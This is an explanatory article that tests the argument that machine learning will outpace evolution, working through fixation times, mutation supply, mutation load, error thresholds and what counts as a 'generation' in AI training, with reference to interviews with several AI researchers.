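# The limits on biological evolution as a yardstick for the pace of machine learning

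## The argument from slow evolution to fast machine learning

Biological evolution is the change in a population's inherited traits over generations. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to data, instead of relying on a programmer to write out the rules. Most machine learning now uses neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Life on Earth took close to four billion years to get from the first replicating molecules to human beings, while a company can train a large neural network in months. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that machine learning should therefore make the same progress in far less time than evolution did, because evolution was slow for reasons that biologists understand fairly well and that do not apply to computers.

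The forecast has weak points that are hard to see when it is stated so briefly, because in that form it seems almost self-evident. Seeing them requires knowing what evolution and machine learning each do in a single round.

### One generation of selection

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 beetles, ten carry a gene variant that makes their shells harder for birds to spot. The variant began as a mutation, an error in copying genetic material from parent to offspring. Carriers leave 3% more offspring on average than non-carriers, an advantage that biologists call the selection coefficient, s, so here s = 0.03. If the population stays at 1,000 and, for simplicity, each beetle has a single parent, the carriers' share rises from 1% to about 1.03% in the next generation. When half the beetles are carriers, the same advantage adds about 0.7 percentage points per generation. Growth slows again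 near 100%, because few non-carriers remain to displace. This process is natural selection, and the variant reaches fixation when every beetle carries it.

Those figures are averages, but a new mutation starts out in a single beetle, which a bird may eat before it breeds. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.03, as in the usual model, the lone carrier has about a 36% chance of leaving none. Genetic drift, the change in the frequency of variants through chance in a finite population, eliminates most new mutations, including most of the beneficial ones. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a blog essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), gives the standard results that a mutation with a 3% advantage has only a 6% chance of reaching fixation and that, when it does, the spread takes hundreds of generations.

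Nothing in this process works out in advance which change to the gene would help. Mutations arise regardless of their usefulness, which is what "blind variation" means, and the birds sort them afterwards.

### One step of gradient descent

Now suppose a neural network has only two parameters (also called weights), w₁ and w₂. It receives two numbers, multiplies the first by w₁ and the second by w₂, and adds the results. Its only training example has the inputs 1 and 2 and the correct output 5. Both parameters start at 0, so the output is 0 and the squared error is 25.

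Calculus then gives the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, which is how fast the error changes as the parameter changes. Here the slopes are −10 for w₁ and −20 for w₂, so raising either parameter would lower the error, and raising w₂ would lower it twice as fast. The algorithm moves each parameter in the direction opposite to its slope, by the size of the slope times a small constant called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, w₁ becomes 0.5 and w₂ becomes 1. The output is now 2.5 and the squared error is 6.25. Another update gives parameters of 0.75 and 1.5, an output of 3.75, and a squared error of about 1.56.

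A gradient step is one such update of all the parameters, in the direction that most reduces the measured error. A training run is the sequence of gradient steps that produces a trained model. A large language model, which learns to predict text, is trained the same way, but it can have many billions of parameters, and each step averages the slopes over a large batch of examples. Engineers measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The toy network needs three FLOP to produce an output: two multiplications and an addition.

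The toy example makes gradient descent look somewhat better than it is. It halves the gap to the right answer at every step, whereas large networks usually gain less per step as training goes on. Gradient descent also requires more than selection, which only needs the beetles to reproduce. Somebody has to define an error that a computer can measure, and that error has to change smoothly enough with the parameters for a slope to exist.

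### The premises

With those terms in hand, the argument comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. It took as long as it did because of specific limits: long generations, rare mutations, finite populations, scarce energy, a small amount of information added per generation, and blind variation.
3. Machine learning lacks those limits, or has them in a much weaker form.
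4. Machine learning has no other limits that slow it down to a comparable degree.
5. Therefore machine learning will cover comparable ground much faster.

The conclusion does not follow without premise 4, which writers who make the argument tend to leave unstated. Machine learning could avoid the limits that slow evolution and still be slowed by limits of its own.

Premise 1 is safe as a claim about history. It shows that a process without foresight produced human brains through small changes, so no law of nature forbids this. It is much less helpful for estimating how long the process has to take. For most of those four billion years, selection favoured whatever helped microbes, plants and animals to reproduce, and only some lineages gained anything from a larger brain. The total time could therefore overstate the difficulty of producing intelligence, though it could also understate it if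 the human lineage was lucky.

The phrase "comparable ground" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. It could mean the whole distance from the first cell to a human being, the distance from an ape's brain to a human one, or the set of abilities a machine would need to do human work. A forecaster who measures evolution's effort over one of these and machine learning's progress over another has not made a valid comparison.

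| Part of the argument | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| Premises 2 and 3, limit by limit | Generation time and what corresponds to a generation in machine learning; Mutation rate and population size; Energy costs in brains and in computers; How much information selection can add per generation; Blind variation compared with gradient descent |
| Premise 4 | What limits the pace of machine learning |
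| What premise 1 implies about the size of the task | Evolution's total computation as a forecasting yardstick; What the rapid rise of humans implies about AI |
| Premise 3 again, if AI systems come to reproduce and compete | AI systems that are themselves varied and selected |
| The conclusion | What the comparison supports |

The claim in the second-to-last row does not fit well with the others. Some writers expect AI systems to undergo their own selection, as copies of software and hardware spread or die out. If they are right, machine learning would still involve evolution, and the question is how fast that new kind of evolution would be.

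### Three meanings of pace

"Faster" is also ambiguous, and this affects every comparison above. It can mean more iterations per unit of time, more improvement per iteration, or more capability gained per unit of computation or energy.

The iteration rate is the number of generations, or of gradient steps, per unit of time. Computers iterate much faster than animals, but the iteration rate is a poor predictor of results. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in a rich medium, or about 26,000 times a year, while a human generation takes about 25 years. Bacteria have iterated faster than animals for as long as animals have existed, yet they remain less intelligent.

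Improvement per iteration is harder to compare. In the examples above, one generation moved a variant from 1% of the beetles to 1.03%, and one gradient step cut a squared error by three quarters. The first figure measures a change in how common a gene is and the second a change in how well a function fits an example, with no way to convert between them. Some theorists have tried to create a common measure by counting the bits of information that selection adds, where a bit is the information needed to halve a set of equally likely possibilities.

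Fast iteration can sometimes make up for small improvements per iteration. A reader raised this point under Yudkowsky's essay, which had mocked the idea of a planner who makes random changes to a strategy and waits hundreds of rounds for a 3% gain. The reader objected that this might be worth trying if each round of testing took little enough time and effort. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said he thought genetic algorithms, programs that mutate candidate solutions and keep the ones that score well, were competitive with humans at tuning a shape to meet several dozen criteria at once, or at writing very short programs with a clear measure of success. He thought they failed on anything larger because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. He made these claims in 2007 and offered no measurements. Running many more tests helps when the space of possibilities is small or when partial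 successes lead to better ones. If the space grows exponentially with the size of the design, a thousand times as many tests may allow only a slightly larger design.

Efficiency, meaning capability per unit of computation or energy, can stay fixed while calendar speed changes a great deal. Suppose a developer can carry out the same training run on 1,000 chips in 100 days or on 10,000 chips in ten days, with no loss from splitting up the work. Both runs use the same number of FLOP and produce the same model, so the larger cluster is ten times faster but no more efficient. Developers can speed up training this way only while they can get more chips and the electricity to run them, so a forecast based on calendar speed must also account for the supply of both.

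### Programmers and training algorithms

Yudkowsky's essay clearly explains how inefficient natural selection is, but it is not about machine learning. It compares natural selection with a human programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

The adaptation in this example is hard to evolve because its parts depend on one another. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to beetles that also carry gene A. While one beetle in a hundred carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, so selection barely favors B until A is common. If an adaptation has many such parts, they have to spread more or less one after another, whereas the programmer writes them all together. Adaptations also don't pass between species. A new venom in snakes does nothing for foxes, while the programmer can post the code on the Internet.

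The essay lists several abilities behind the programmer's advantage. People can design a part with later additions in mind and make coordinated changes to several parts at once. They can also learn from a single test, locate a problem and think about it abstractly, and judge which tweaks are worth trying.

Gradient descent has some of these abilities and lacks others. It changes all the parameters at once, using slopes that show which adjustments would reduce the error fastest, so it can partly locate a problem and choose a fix. It does not look ahead, and each step follows the slope at the current position even when later steps will have to reverse it. Nor does it reason about why an output was wrong, and networks trained from scratch commonly need far more examples than a person would. So a large advantage of programmers over evolution does not carry over to training algorithms. Gradient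 descent falls somewhere between natural selection and a good engineer, but the 2007 essay does not help determine where.

Both comparisons bear on AI. Human researchers choose a network's structure, its data and its measure of error, and gradient descent then sets the parameters. Comparing evolution with a human designer is relevant to how quickly researchers find better methods, while comparing it with a training algorithm is relevant to what a given training run can achieve. A trained system that could itself design software would belong with the human designers, even though the algorithm that produced it would not.

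The programmer's advantage over evolution is more in speed than in results. Yudkowsky granted that biology still outdid the best human technology in some respects. For example, he noted that no engineer could build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. Technology did better in other respects, since evolution had, by his count, produced a freely rotating wheel only three times.

### Recent versions of the argument

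More recent statements of the contrast usually set human biology against technology as a whole. Rambler's *Эволюция человека не успевает за развитием ИИ, считают ученые* (roughly, "Human evolution is not keeping up with the development of AI, scientists believe"), a Russian news report on an article in the journal *Science China Information Sciences*, says that the human brain came close to its present volume about 300,000 years ago and that its basic structure and signalling have changed very little since. It says that AI systems, by contrast, change within months or even weeks, and that developers can rework a model's architecture and redeploy it worldwide within weeks. The report adds that this calendar speed has not made AI more energy-efficient, and that training large models still takes enormous amounts of electricity.

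The 300,000 years are weaker evidence for premise 2 than they appear, because a trait that has stopped changing shows little about how fast selection could have changed it. The period contains at least 10,000 human generations. By Yudkowsky's figures, a variant with a 1% advantage spreads through a population of a million in about 2,800 generations, so selection had time to fix several such variants in sequence, and others at the same time. If the brain nevertheless stayed much the same, slow spread is probably not the main reason. The disadvantages of a bigger or differently built brain may have outweighed the benefits. The skull and the body's energy supply are obvious candidates for what limited it, and Rambler reports that both constrain the brain's working memory and parallel processing.

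In *Intelligence creates the future, and the future is here*, the Chinese computer scientist Deyi Li (2026) divides human history into three cognitive revolutions. The first came with writing and education about 5,000 years ago, the second with the growth of science over the past 500 years, and the third is under way with AI based on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Li writes that organisms evolve over tens of thousands to millions of years, and that more than 100,000 years of natural human evolution did far less for civilisation than the invention of writing and education. On this account, civilisation began to develop much faster when people started to store knowledge outside their genes, thousands of years before anyone trained a neural network. AI continues a trend that human designers and teachers started, and Li's history is evidence about their work much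 more than about gradient descent.

manlius, in *Engineered by slow time, living in (too) fast time*, an essay written after the launch of the Artemis II Moon mission, gives a similar explanation. Biology adapts through mutation, selection and the turnover of generations, while technology accumulates in language, institutions, machines and code, and can spread as fast as people communicate. The essay's worry, like that of the article in Rambler's report, is that human institutions will fail to keep up. Neither is a forecast of how capable AI will become.

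The essay also describes earlier periods when technology changed faster than the institutions around it, including the growth of industrial cities and the spread of fossil fuels. These cases are a problem for the argument that machines will become capable quickly because evolution is slow. Steam engines could also improve without mutations or new generations growing up, yet two centuries of improvement brought them no closer to human intelligence.

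## Generation time and what corresponds to a generation in machine learning

Long generation time is the easiest of evolution's limits to quantify. Biologists have a formula for how many generations a beneficial variant needs to spread, and multiplying that number by the length of a generation gives the time in years. Machine learning has no obvious equivalent of a generation, so a forecaster's estimate of its speed advantage depends heavily on the unit chosen.

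### How long a beneficial variant takes to spread

Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* uses this approximation for the time to fixation:

generations to fixation ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

Here N is the number of individuals in the population, s is the selection coefficient and ln is the natural logarithm. The count starts when the variant first appears, so it leaves out the time before the right mutation occurs. It also applies only to the few variants that escape early loss through drift.

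The formula comes from tracking the ratio of carriers to non-carriers. A new variant starts with one carrier and about N non-carriers, a ratio of about 1/N. Because carriers leave 1 + s times as many offspring as non-carriers, the ratio grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. When only one non-carrier remains, the ratio is about N, so it has grown by a factor of about N². When s is small, that takes about ln(N²)/s = 2 ln(N)/s generations.

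If N = 100,000 and s = 0.03, twice the natural logarithm of N is about 23.03, so the variant needs 23.03/0.03, or about 768, generations. It takes half of them to spread from one individual to half the population, and the rest to displace the remaining non-carriers.

At 25 years per human generation, 768 generations take 19,200 years. The *E. coli* in a laboratory experiment described below go through about 6.3 generations a day, so they would take about 122 days.

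| N | s | Generations to fixation | Humans | Laboratory *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 768 | 19,200 years | 122 days |
| 100 million | 0.03 | 1,228 | 30,700 years | 196 days |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 7,675 | 192,000 years | 3.4 years |

A variant takes only 60% longer to spread through a population a thousand times larger, because the time depends on the logarithm of N. If its advantage is one tenth as large, it takes ten times as long. These times are averages, and Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion under his essay that he would be very surprised by a case ten times faster or slower. Some variants break the formula's assumptions. In a species with two copies of each gene, for example, a variant that helps only individuals with two copies of it spreads much more slowly at first, because nearly all the early carriers have just one.

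In *Metaphors for Biology*, Clamons compares species by imagining that every generation lasts one second. On that scale, people began large-scale farming about seven minutes ago, and 768 generations take almost 13 minutes. If a variant with a 3% advantage had appeared among the first farmers, and their population had stayed at 100,000, about three quarters of the population would carry it today.

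### Eighty thousand generations in the laboratory

By these figures bacteria have a 57,000-fold advantage over humans in generation time, which makes it seem decisive. The biologist Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment is a good test of this. Researchers have kept twelve separate lines of *E. coli* growing for more than 35 years in the same simple, low-glucose medium. Each day they move a hundredth of each culture to fresh medium, and the bacteria divide six or seven times before the glucose runs out. The lines have passed through 80,000 generations, which would take humans two million years.

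The bacteria did not keep improving roughly in proportion to the number of generations, as they should have if generation time were the main limit. Clamons reports that fitness, meaning how well the bacteria reproduce in that medium compared with their ancestor, rose by about 40% in each line over the first 1,800 or so generations, which took less than ten months. After that the gains became much smaller, though they never stopped. Cell volume followed a similar pattern. It doubled in the first 1,800 generations, then reached 2.5 times the ancestor's after nearly 10,000 and 3.5 times after about 50,000.

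The researchers kept the daily routine the same throughout, so longer generations cannot explain the slowdown. It more likely happened because the mutations with large benefits spread first, and only those with small benefits remained. The formula gives about 370 generations for a variant with a 10% advantage to spread through a population of 100 million, and about 7,400 for one with a 0.5% advantage.

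The medium also contains citrate, which ordinary *E. coli* cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one line evolved the ability to do so. That ability depended on mutations about 6,000 generations earlier that changed how the cells process acetate. None of the other eleven lines has evolved it, despite having the same medium and generation time. Across all twelve lines to date, this is one success in roughly 900,000 generations.

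The next adaptation came much sooner. The citrate eaters released carbon-rich waste, and within about 900 generations another lineage in the same flask had become far better at consuming it. This new food source made mutations useful that had not been useful during tens of thousands of generations on glucose.

Strong selection can also achieve a lot in few generations. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyayev and his student Lyudmila Trut bred silver foxes by choosing the friendliest animals in each generation as parents. According to Clamons, the first four foxes that sought human attention appeared after six generations, and after thirty, half of the foxes sought it. By contrast, wild barley took almost 10,000 generations of cultivation to become a recognisable crop. The foxes probably already varied considerably in temperament, so the breeders could select for friendliness at once. Short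 generations speed up evolution when useful variants are available and selection favours them strongly, but they help much less when either condition is missing.

### Why fast breeders did not become intelligent first

The human lineage split from the other great apes about 300,000 generations ago, or about three and a half days ago on Clamons's clock, which counts each generation as one second. Lenski's bacteria would take about 130 years to go through as many generations. Bacteria have existed for more than three billion years, so something other than a shortage of generations must have limited their evolution.

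One explanation is that selection rarely favoured the first steps. Brains require bodies with many cells. Clamons estimates that the first many-celled organisms took about 800 billion generations to evolve, or 26,000 years at one generation per second, but warns that the figure is hard to pin down. Yet when scientists at the University of Minnesota grew single-celled baker's yeast and started each new culture from the bottom of the test tube, where the fastest-sinking cells collect, all ten populations formed many-celled clumps within about 400 generations. A clump of yeast is far simpler than an animal with different tissues, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that much of that time passed in conditions where clumping brought no benefit.

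Bacteria also lack sexual recombination, the mixing of two parents' genetic material. When useful mutations arise in two bacteria, their descendants compete, whereas sexual reproduction can combine both mutations in one individual. Clamons writes that even a huge population of bacteria is therefore less genetically diverse than a small tribe of monkeys. The lack of recombination cannot be the whole explanation either, because fruit flies reproduce sexually, have brains and can grow from egg to adult in under two weeks, yet they have not become intelligent.

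A third possibility is that intelligence itself requires long generations. Large brains take years to grow, and learning is useful only to an animal that lives long enough to apply what it has learned. If so, long generations are partly a consequence of intelligence, and evolution could not have produced human intelligence sooner just by shortening them.

Machine learning avoids part of the relearning that each biological generation has to do. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training from rewards for what a system does), made this point in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, while a digital system could learn once and its copies could start with what it had learned. He expected this advantage to matter much more than learning from people.

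### What to count as a generation

A biological generation combines reproduction, variation and a test of how well each variant does. In machine learning these happen at different times, so a gradient step, a training run and a model release each resemble a generation in some respects.

A gradient step changes the parameters and passes the new values to the next step, much as offspring inherit mutated genes. How long a step takes depends on the model, the chips and the amount of text in each batch. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025). If we assume that each step used 15 million tokens and the whole run lasted 100 days, training would have taken a million steps of about nine seconds each.

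A training run that starts from random parameters inherits the network structure, data and training settings of earlier models, which researchers vary from run to run, but it doesn't inherit parameter values. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, judged in 2025 that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile. A run that starts later with better chips and methods may outperform a very long one. Epoch AI expected the largest runs to reach nine months around 2027, and attributed about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018 to longer runs. So if a training run is a generation, generations in machine learning became longer during a period of rapid progress.

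Developers can release models more quickly by training an existing model further instead of starting again. In July 2026 Epoch AI published figures on how long each model had led its Capabilities Index, which combines language models' results on many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

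The seven-week figure partly reflects competition, because leads get shorter when more companies release models on different dates, even if no company is working faster. Epoch AI's release dates allow a more direct estimate for one developer. Anthropic released six versions of Claude Opus between May 2025 and May 2026, or about one every 74 days.

| Candidate for a generation | Duration | Compared with a human generation | Compared with a generation of Lenski's *E. coli* |
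|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | About 9 seconds (example above) | 90 million times shorter | 1,600 times shorter |
| Median lead on Epoch AI's index | About 7 weeks | 190 times shorter | 310 times longer |
| Training run | 100 days (example above) | 90 times shorter | 630 times longer |
| Longest worthwhile training run | About 9 months | 33 times shorter | 1,700 times longer |

The advantage over humans is therefore between 33-fold and 90-million-fold, with the upper figure more than a million times the lower. For bacteria, even the direction of the comparison depends on what counts as a generation, because a gradient step is much shorter than a bacterial generation and a training run is much longer.

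None of these durations can stand in for a generation in the fixation formula. At nine seconds each, 768 gradient steps would take under two hours, while 768 leads of seven weeks would take 103 years. Neither figure is a valid prediction about AI, because improvements to AI systems do not have to spread through reproduction. Yudkowsky compares a gene to a Henry Ford without investors or imitators, who has to sell each car to buy the parts for 1.01 more until he has made a million. An AI developer who finds a better training method can use it in every later model, and competitors can adopt it as soon as they learn of it.

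The delay between trying something and finding out how well it worked may be a more useful counterpart to generation time. This delay is very short in pretraining, the first phase of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The correct next word is already in the data, so only the computation takes time.

Reinforcement learning can involve much longer delays. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained that in its simple form a model may take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of actions before it produces a solution that can be scored, and it learns nothing from the attempt until then. He expects value functions to shorten the wait by estimating partway through how well an attempt is going, as a chess player can tell that losing a piece was bad before the game ends. Without such an estimate, a task that takes a week in the real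 world gives no feedback for a week, however fast the chips are. Developers can get more feedback by running many attempts at once, but the first feedback still takes a week.

### Pretraining as evolution or as a lifetime

A forecaster also has to decide what to compare a whole training run with. A 100-day pretraining run is some 15 billion times faster than evolution, which has taken about four billion years, and about 55 times faster than a childhood of perhaps 15 years. In discussions with Patel in 2025 and 2026, four prominent researchers disagreed about what pretraining corresponds to in human terms.

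Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, came closest to equating pretraining with evolution. He called pretraining "crappy evolution" because it gives a model built-in knowledge and abilities that later training can start from. But he did not think the two processes work alike. Evolution gave zebras the ability to run after their mothers within minutes of birth, whereas a language model gets its abilities by imitating what people have put on the Internet. He was therefore very wary of comparing models with animals.

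Patel objected that evolution gives an animal a way of learning, while pretraining gives a model knowledge. The human genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain, so much must develop after birth. Karpathy partly agreed. He said that in pretraining the network picks up facts and also develops internal procedures for solving problems and for learning from the text it is given. Only the procedures resemble what Patel thinks evolution supplied. Karpathy suspected that the facts were holding models back, and wanted researchers to find ways to remove some of them while keeping the procedures.

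In Patel's *Dario Amodei* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, placed both pretraining and reinforcement learning between human evolution and human learning when trying to explain why models need so much more data than people. Someone who took in 50,000 words a day would reach about 270 million by the age of 15, while Llama 3's training data was roughly 55,000 times larger. Amodei suggested that a network starts with random parameters, whereas a human brain starts with regions already connected to its inputs and outputs. Part of a training run would then make up for what people inherit. He said he did not have the full answer, and guessed that the puzzle would not matter in practice.

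In his interview, Sutskever gave a good reason to doubt that inherited knowledge explains the difference. Vision and movement were useful to our ancestors for many millions of years, so children may well inherit a lot of help in learning them. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for that, yet people learn them well. He took this as a sign that people have a better general way of learning. Evolution must have produced that too, so the argument supports Patel's view that evolution supplied a learning method. It also suggests that pretraining has not yet supplied an equally good one.

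The remaining disagreement is about how well a model learns after training. Amodei said that trained models are very good at learning from their context, the text they can draw on while answering, which can run to a million tokens. Sutskever thought that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He thought a 15-year-old, having seen a tiny fraction of the data, knows much less than a model but understands what they know more deeply. He granted that pretraining is meant to fill the roles of both evolution and childhood, but saw no real human equivalent to it. The comparison with evolution holds up fairly well if Amodei is right, since a long process that used a lot of data has then produced an efficient learner, but less well if Sutskever is right that models still learn poorly.

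Sutton objected to pretraining on other grounds, arguing that it does not give a model a sound starting point for learning from experience. He said a language model learns what a person would say and has no goal against which to judge whether its answer was right. He also argued that animals learn by acting and seeing what happens, and that supervised learning (learning from examples of correct output) does not occur in nature. Patel replied that children imitate, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that Arctic hunters have to learn seal hunting by copying their elders because nobody could work out all the steps alone. Sutton accepted the example but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error.

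Patel also pointed out that language models further trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, since a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation but has to learn about the physical world by experience. Even if he is right about animals, a training method can work without having a counterpart in nature, so his argument about goals is stronger. The Olympiad result weakens that argument mainly for tasks with checkable answers.

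Karpathy's remark about imitation also undermines the figure of 15 billion. There were no intelligent beings to copy when evolution began, whereas pretraining starts with trillions of words written by people who had evolved brains and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge to draw on. A forecaster who treats a 100-day run as equivalent to four billion years of evolution is crediting the computer with much of those people's work.

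## Mutation rate and population size

The formula for the time to fixation measures time from when a beneficial variant first appears, but the wait for that variant can be longer than its spread. The wait depends on both the mutation rate and the population size.

### The wait for a beneficial mutation

*Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the example of a population with a million copies of a gene, where each position has a 1 in 100 million chance of an error each time the gene is copied. A particular mutation then appears about once in 100 generations. If the mutation gives a 3% advantage, it has a 6% chance of spreading each time it appears, so the average wait for one that succeeds is 100/0.06, or about 1,700 generations (42,000 years for humans). The spread then takes another 920 generations.

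About one such wait in twenty would last more than 5,000 generations. The average wait could also be longer than in the example, because an error can replace a letter of DNA with any of three others. If only one of the three helps, the average wait is about three times as long.

The 6% comes from a rule of thumb that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927: a new variant with a small advantage s reaches fixation with probability 2s. Let p be the chance that the variant escapes early loss. Its first carrier has a Poisson-distributed number of offspring with a mean of 1 + s, and each of them starts a line of descent that dies out with probability 1 − p. The variant disappears only if all of these lines die out, so

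1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

When s is small, the solution is close to p = 2s. For s = 0.03 the exact solution is 5.8%.

The rule overestimates the chance of success for large advantages. At s = 0.5 it gives 100%, while the equation gives 58%. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations that introduced a single variant into a population of 250,000, repeated 200,000 times for each value of s. The share of variants that spread stayed close to 2s when s was small and fell below it as s grew. The rule also assumes that chance gives individuals fairly similar numbers of offspring. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the more general form 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring, which is about 1 in the usual model. If a few individuals produce most of the next generation and the variance is 10, a variant with a 3%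 advantage has only a 0.6% chance of spreading.

Usually more than one mutation would help. Let U be the average number of new beneficial mutations per genome per generation. A haploid population, whose members have one copy of each gene, gets N × U of them in each generation, and each has a probability of 2s of spreading. That gives

beneficial fixations per generation ≈ 2NUs

With N = 10,000, U = 10⁻⁶ and s = 0.03, the rate is 0.0006 fixations per generation, or one every 1,700 generations. Humans are diploid, with two copies of each gene, so N people carry 2N genomes and the rate becomes 4NUs. *Is adaptation limited by mutation?* uses this form, where s is the advantage of carrying one copy of the mutation.

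The formula depends on population size N and mutation rate U only through their product, so a population ten times larger has the same effect as a mutation rate ten times higher. Rare mutations and finite populations appear as separate limits in the argument for fast machine learning, but they are a single limit on the supply of variants.

In some species, a shortage of mutations may hardly limit adaptation. The usual estimates for the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* imply that a given mutation arises about once in 200 generations. But *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation*, a study of recent adaptation in *Ace*, a gene in which some mutations protect flies from insecticides, suggests a much higher rate. It concludes that over the past 1,000 to 1,500 generations such mutations must have arisen at least once every 20 generations, and more likely at least once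 every two.

The usual estimates of population size are too low for counting new mutations because they are based on genetic diversity. Diversity reflects the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of drift as the real one. *Understanding Adaptation in Large Populations* (Barton, 2010) explains why this can be far below the actual number of individuals. Occasional population crashes remove diversity, and so does the spread of a successful variant, because the stretch of genome around it spreads too. Bacteria, insects and mammals differ in diversity by only about a factor of ten, although their numbers differ far more. A fly species can therefore have a modest long-run effective size and still produce an enormous number of mutations in a single year.

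### Why a higher mutation rate can slow adaptation

According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026), most new mutations have no effect on fitness, and far more of the rest are harmful than beneficial. A higher mutation rate produces more of both harmful and beneficial mutations.

Biologists call the resulting loss of fitness the mutation load. Suppose each offspring in a large asexual population gets U_d new harmful mutations on average. A fraction e^(−U_d) of offspring get none. At equilibrium, individuals without harmful mutations must exactly replace themselves, but only that fraction of their offspring also have none. They must therefore leave e^(U_d) times as many offspring as the average individual, so average fitness is e^(−U_d) times the fittest individuals' fitness. The loss is about 10% if U_d is 0.1, and 63% if U_d is 1.

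This result doesn't depend on how harmful each mutation is, because milder mutations stay in the population longer and build up. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* gives the average number of harmful mutations per individual as U_d/s, where s here is the fraction by which each mutation reduces fitness. If U_d is 0.1 and each mutation reduces fitness by 1%, the average individual carries about ten.

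Species differ greatly in how much extra mutation they could tolerate. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* includes estimates of the number of mutations per generation in the functional part of the genome, about 0.0008 for *E. coli* and 0.19 for fruit flies. If all of these were harmful, they would reduce average fitness, relative to the best genotype, by under 0.1% in the bacterium and 17% in the fly. With a hundred times as many mutations, the bacterium's reduction would be about 8%. For the fly, the same calculation gives an average fitness of a few billionths of the best, which means extinction.

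In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) tested increases of this size in bacteria. They engineered strains with four different mutation rates, the highest up to 100 times normal, let them evolve for 3,000 generations, and then measured their growth in the original environment and in more than 90 new chemical ones. They found that the high rates held adaptation back. But moderate increases can help. *Inactivation of a Mismatch-Repair System Diversifies Genotypic Landscape of Escherichia coli* summarises several experiments in which strains with intermediate mutation rates produced the fittest lineages, while very high rates impaired adaptation and sometimes survival.

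The load lowers average fitness but leaves the best genotype in the population. At a still higher mutation rate, that genotype disappears. The chemist Manfred Eigen described this limit, the error threshold, in 1971. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains it with two genotypes. In one version, the better genotype has three offspring and the other has two, but mutations spoil twice as large a share of the better one's offspring. When mutations spoil 20% of the better genotype's offspring and 10% of the other's, the better one leaves 2.4 intact copies and the other leaves 1.8. At 50% and 25%, both leave 1.5, which is the threshold. At 60% and 30%, the better genotype leaves 1.2 and the other 1.4, so the inferior one takes over.

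In the example, the population survives past this point and dies out only when mutations spoil more than half of the inferior genotype's offspring. Bull and his co-authors therefore argue that drugs which kill viruses by raising their mutation rate work by driving the viral population extinct, rather than by pushing it over an error threshold, as virologists had often assumed.

Long genomes reach the error threshold at lower error rates. With an error rate of u per position, the chance of copying L positions without a mistake is about e^(−uL). A genotype that reproduces σ times as fast as its mutants can persist only if σe^(−uL) exceeds 1, so L must be less than ln(σ)/u. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* gives an example in which a 1% error rate limits the sequence to about 100 letters. The same inequality limits how much information selection can maintain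 against mutation. In *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold*, the threshold was also roughly inversely proportional to genome length.

The simple formula makes unrealistic assumptions about fitness. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* points out that most studies of the error threshold assume one superior sequence and no lethal mutations, and that different assumptions can move the threshold or remove it. The threshold depends only weakly on population size, though, so a larger population cannot make up for too many copying errors.

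### Why mutation rates differ between species

If harmful mutations are so much more common than beneficial ones, selection should keep lowering the mutation rate. Michael Lynch, an evolutionary biologist, proposed that genetic drift eventually stops this decline. For example, a gene variant might slightly impair DNA repair, so that one offspring in 10,000 gets an extra mutation that lowers its fitness by 1%. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* gives Lynch's estimate that, in a sexual species, the strength of selection against such a variant is about equal to the reduction in fitness from one generation's extra mutations. Recombination soon separates the variant from most of the damage it has caused. In this example, the variant's disadvantage is 0.01/10,000, or one in a million.

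Selection reliably outweighs drift only when an advantage or disadvantage is well above 1/Nₑ, where Nₑ is the effective population size. The faulty repair gene spreads or disappears almost entirely by chance in a population with an Nₑ of 10,000, but selection removes it in one with an Nₑ of 100 million. Large populations should therefore evolve more accurate copying. Lynch calls the level at which improvement stops the "drift barrier".

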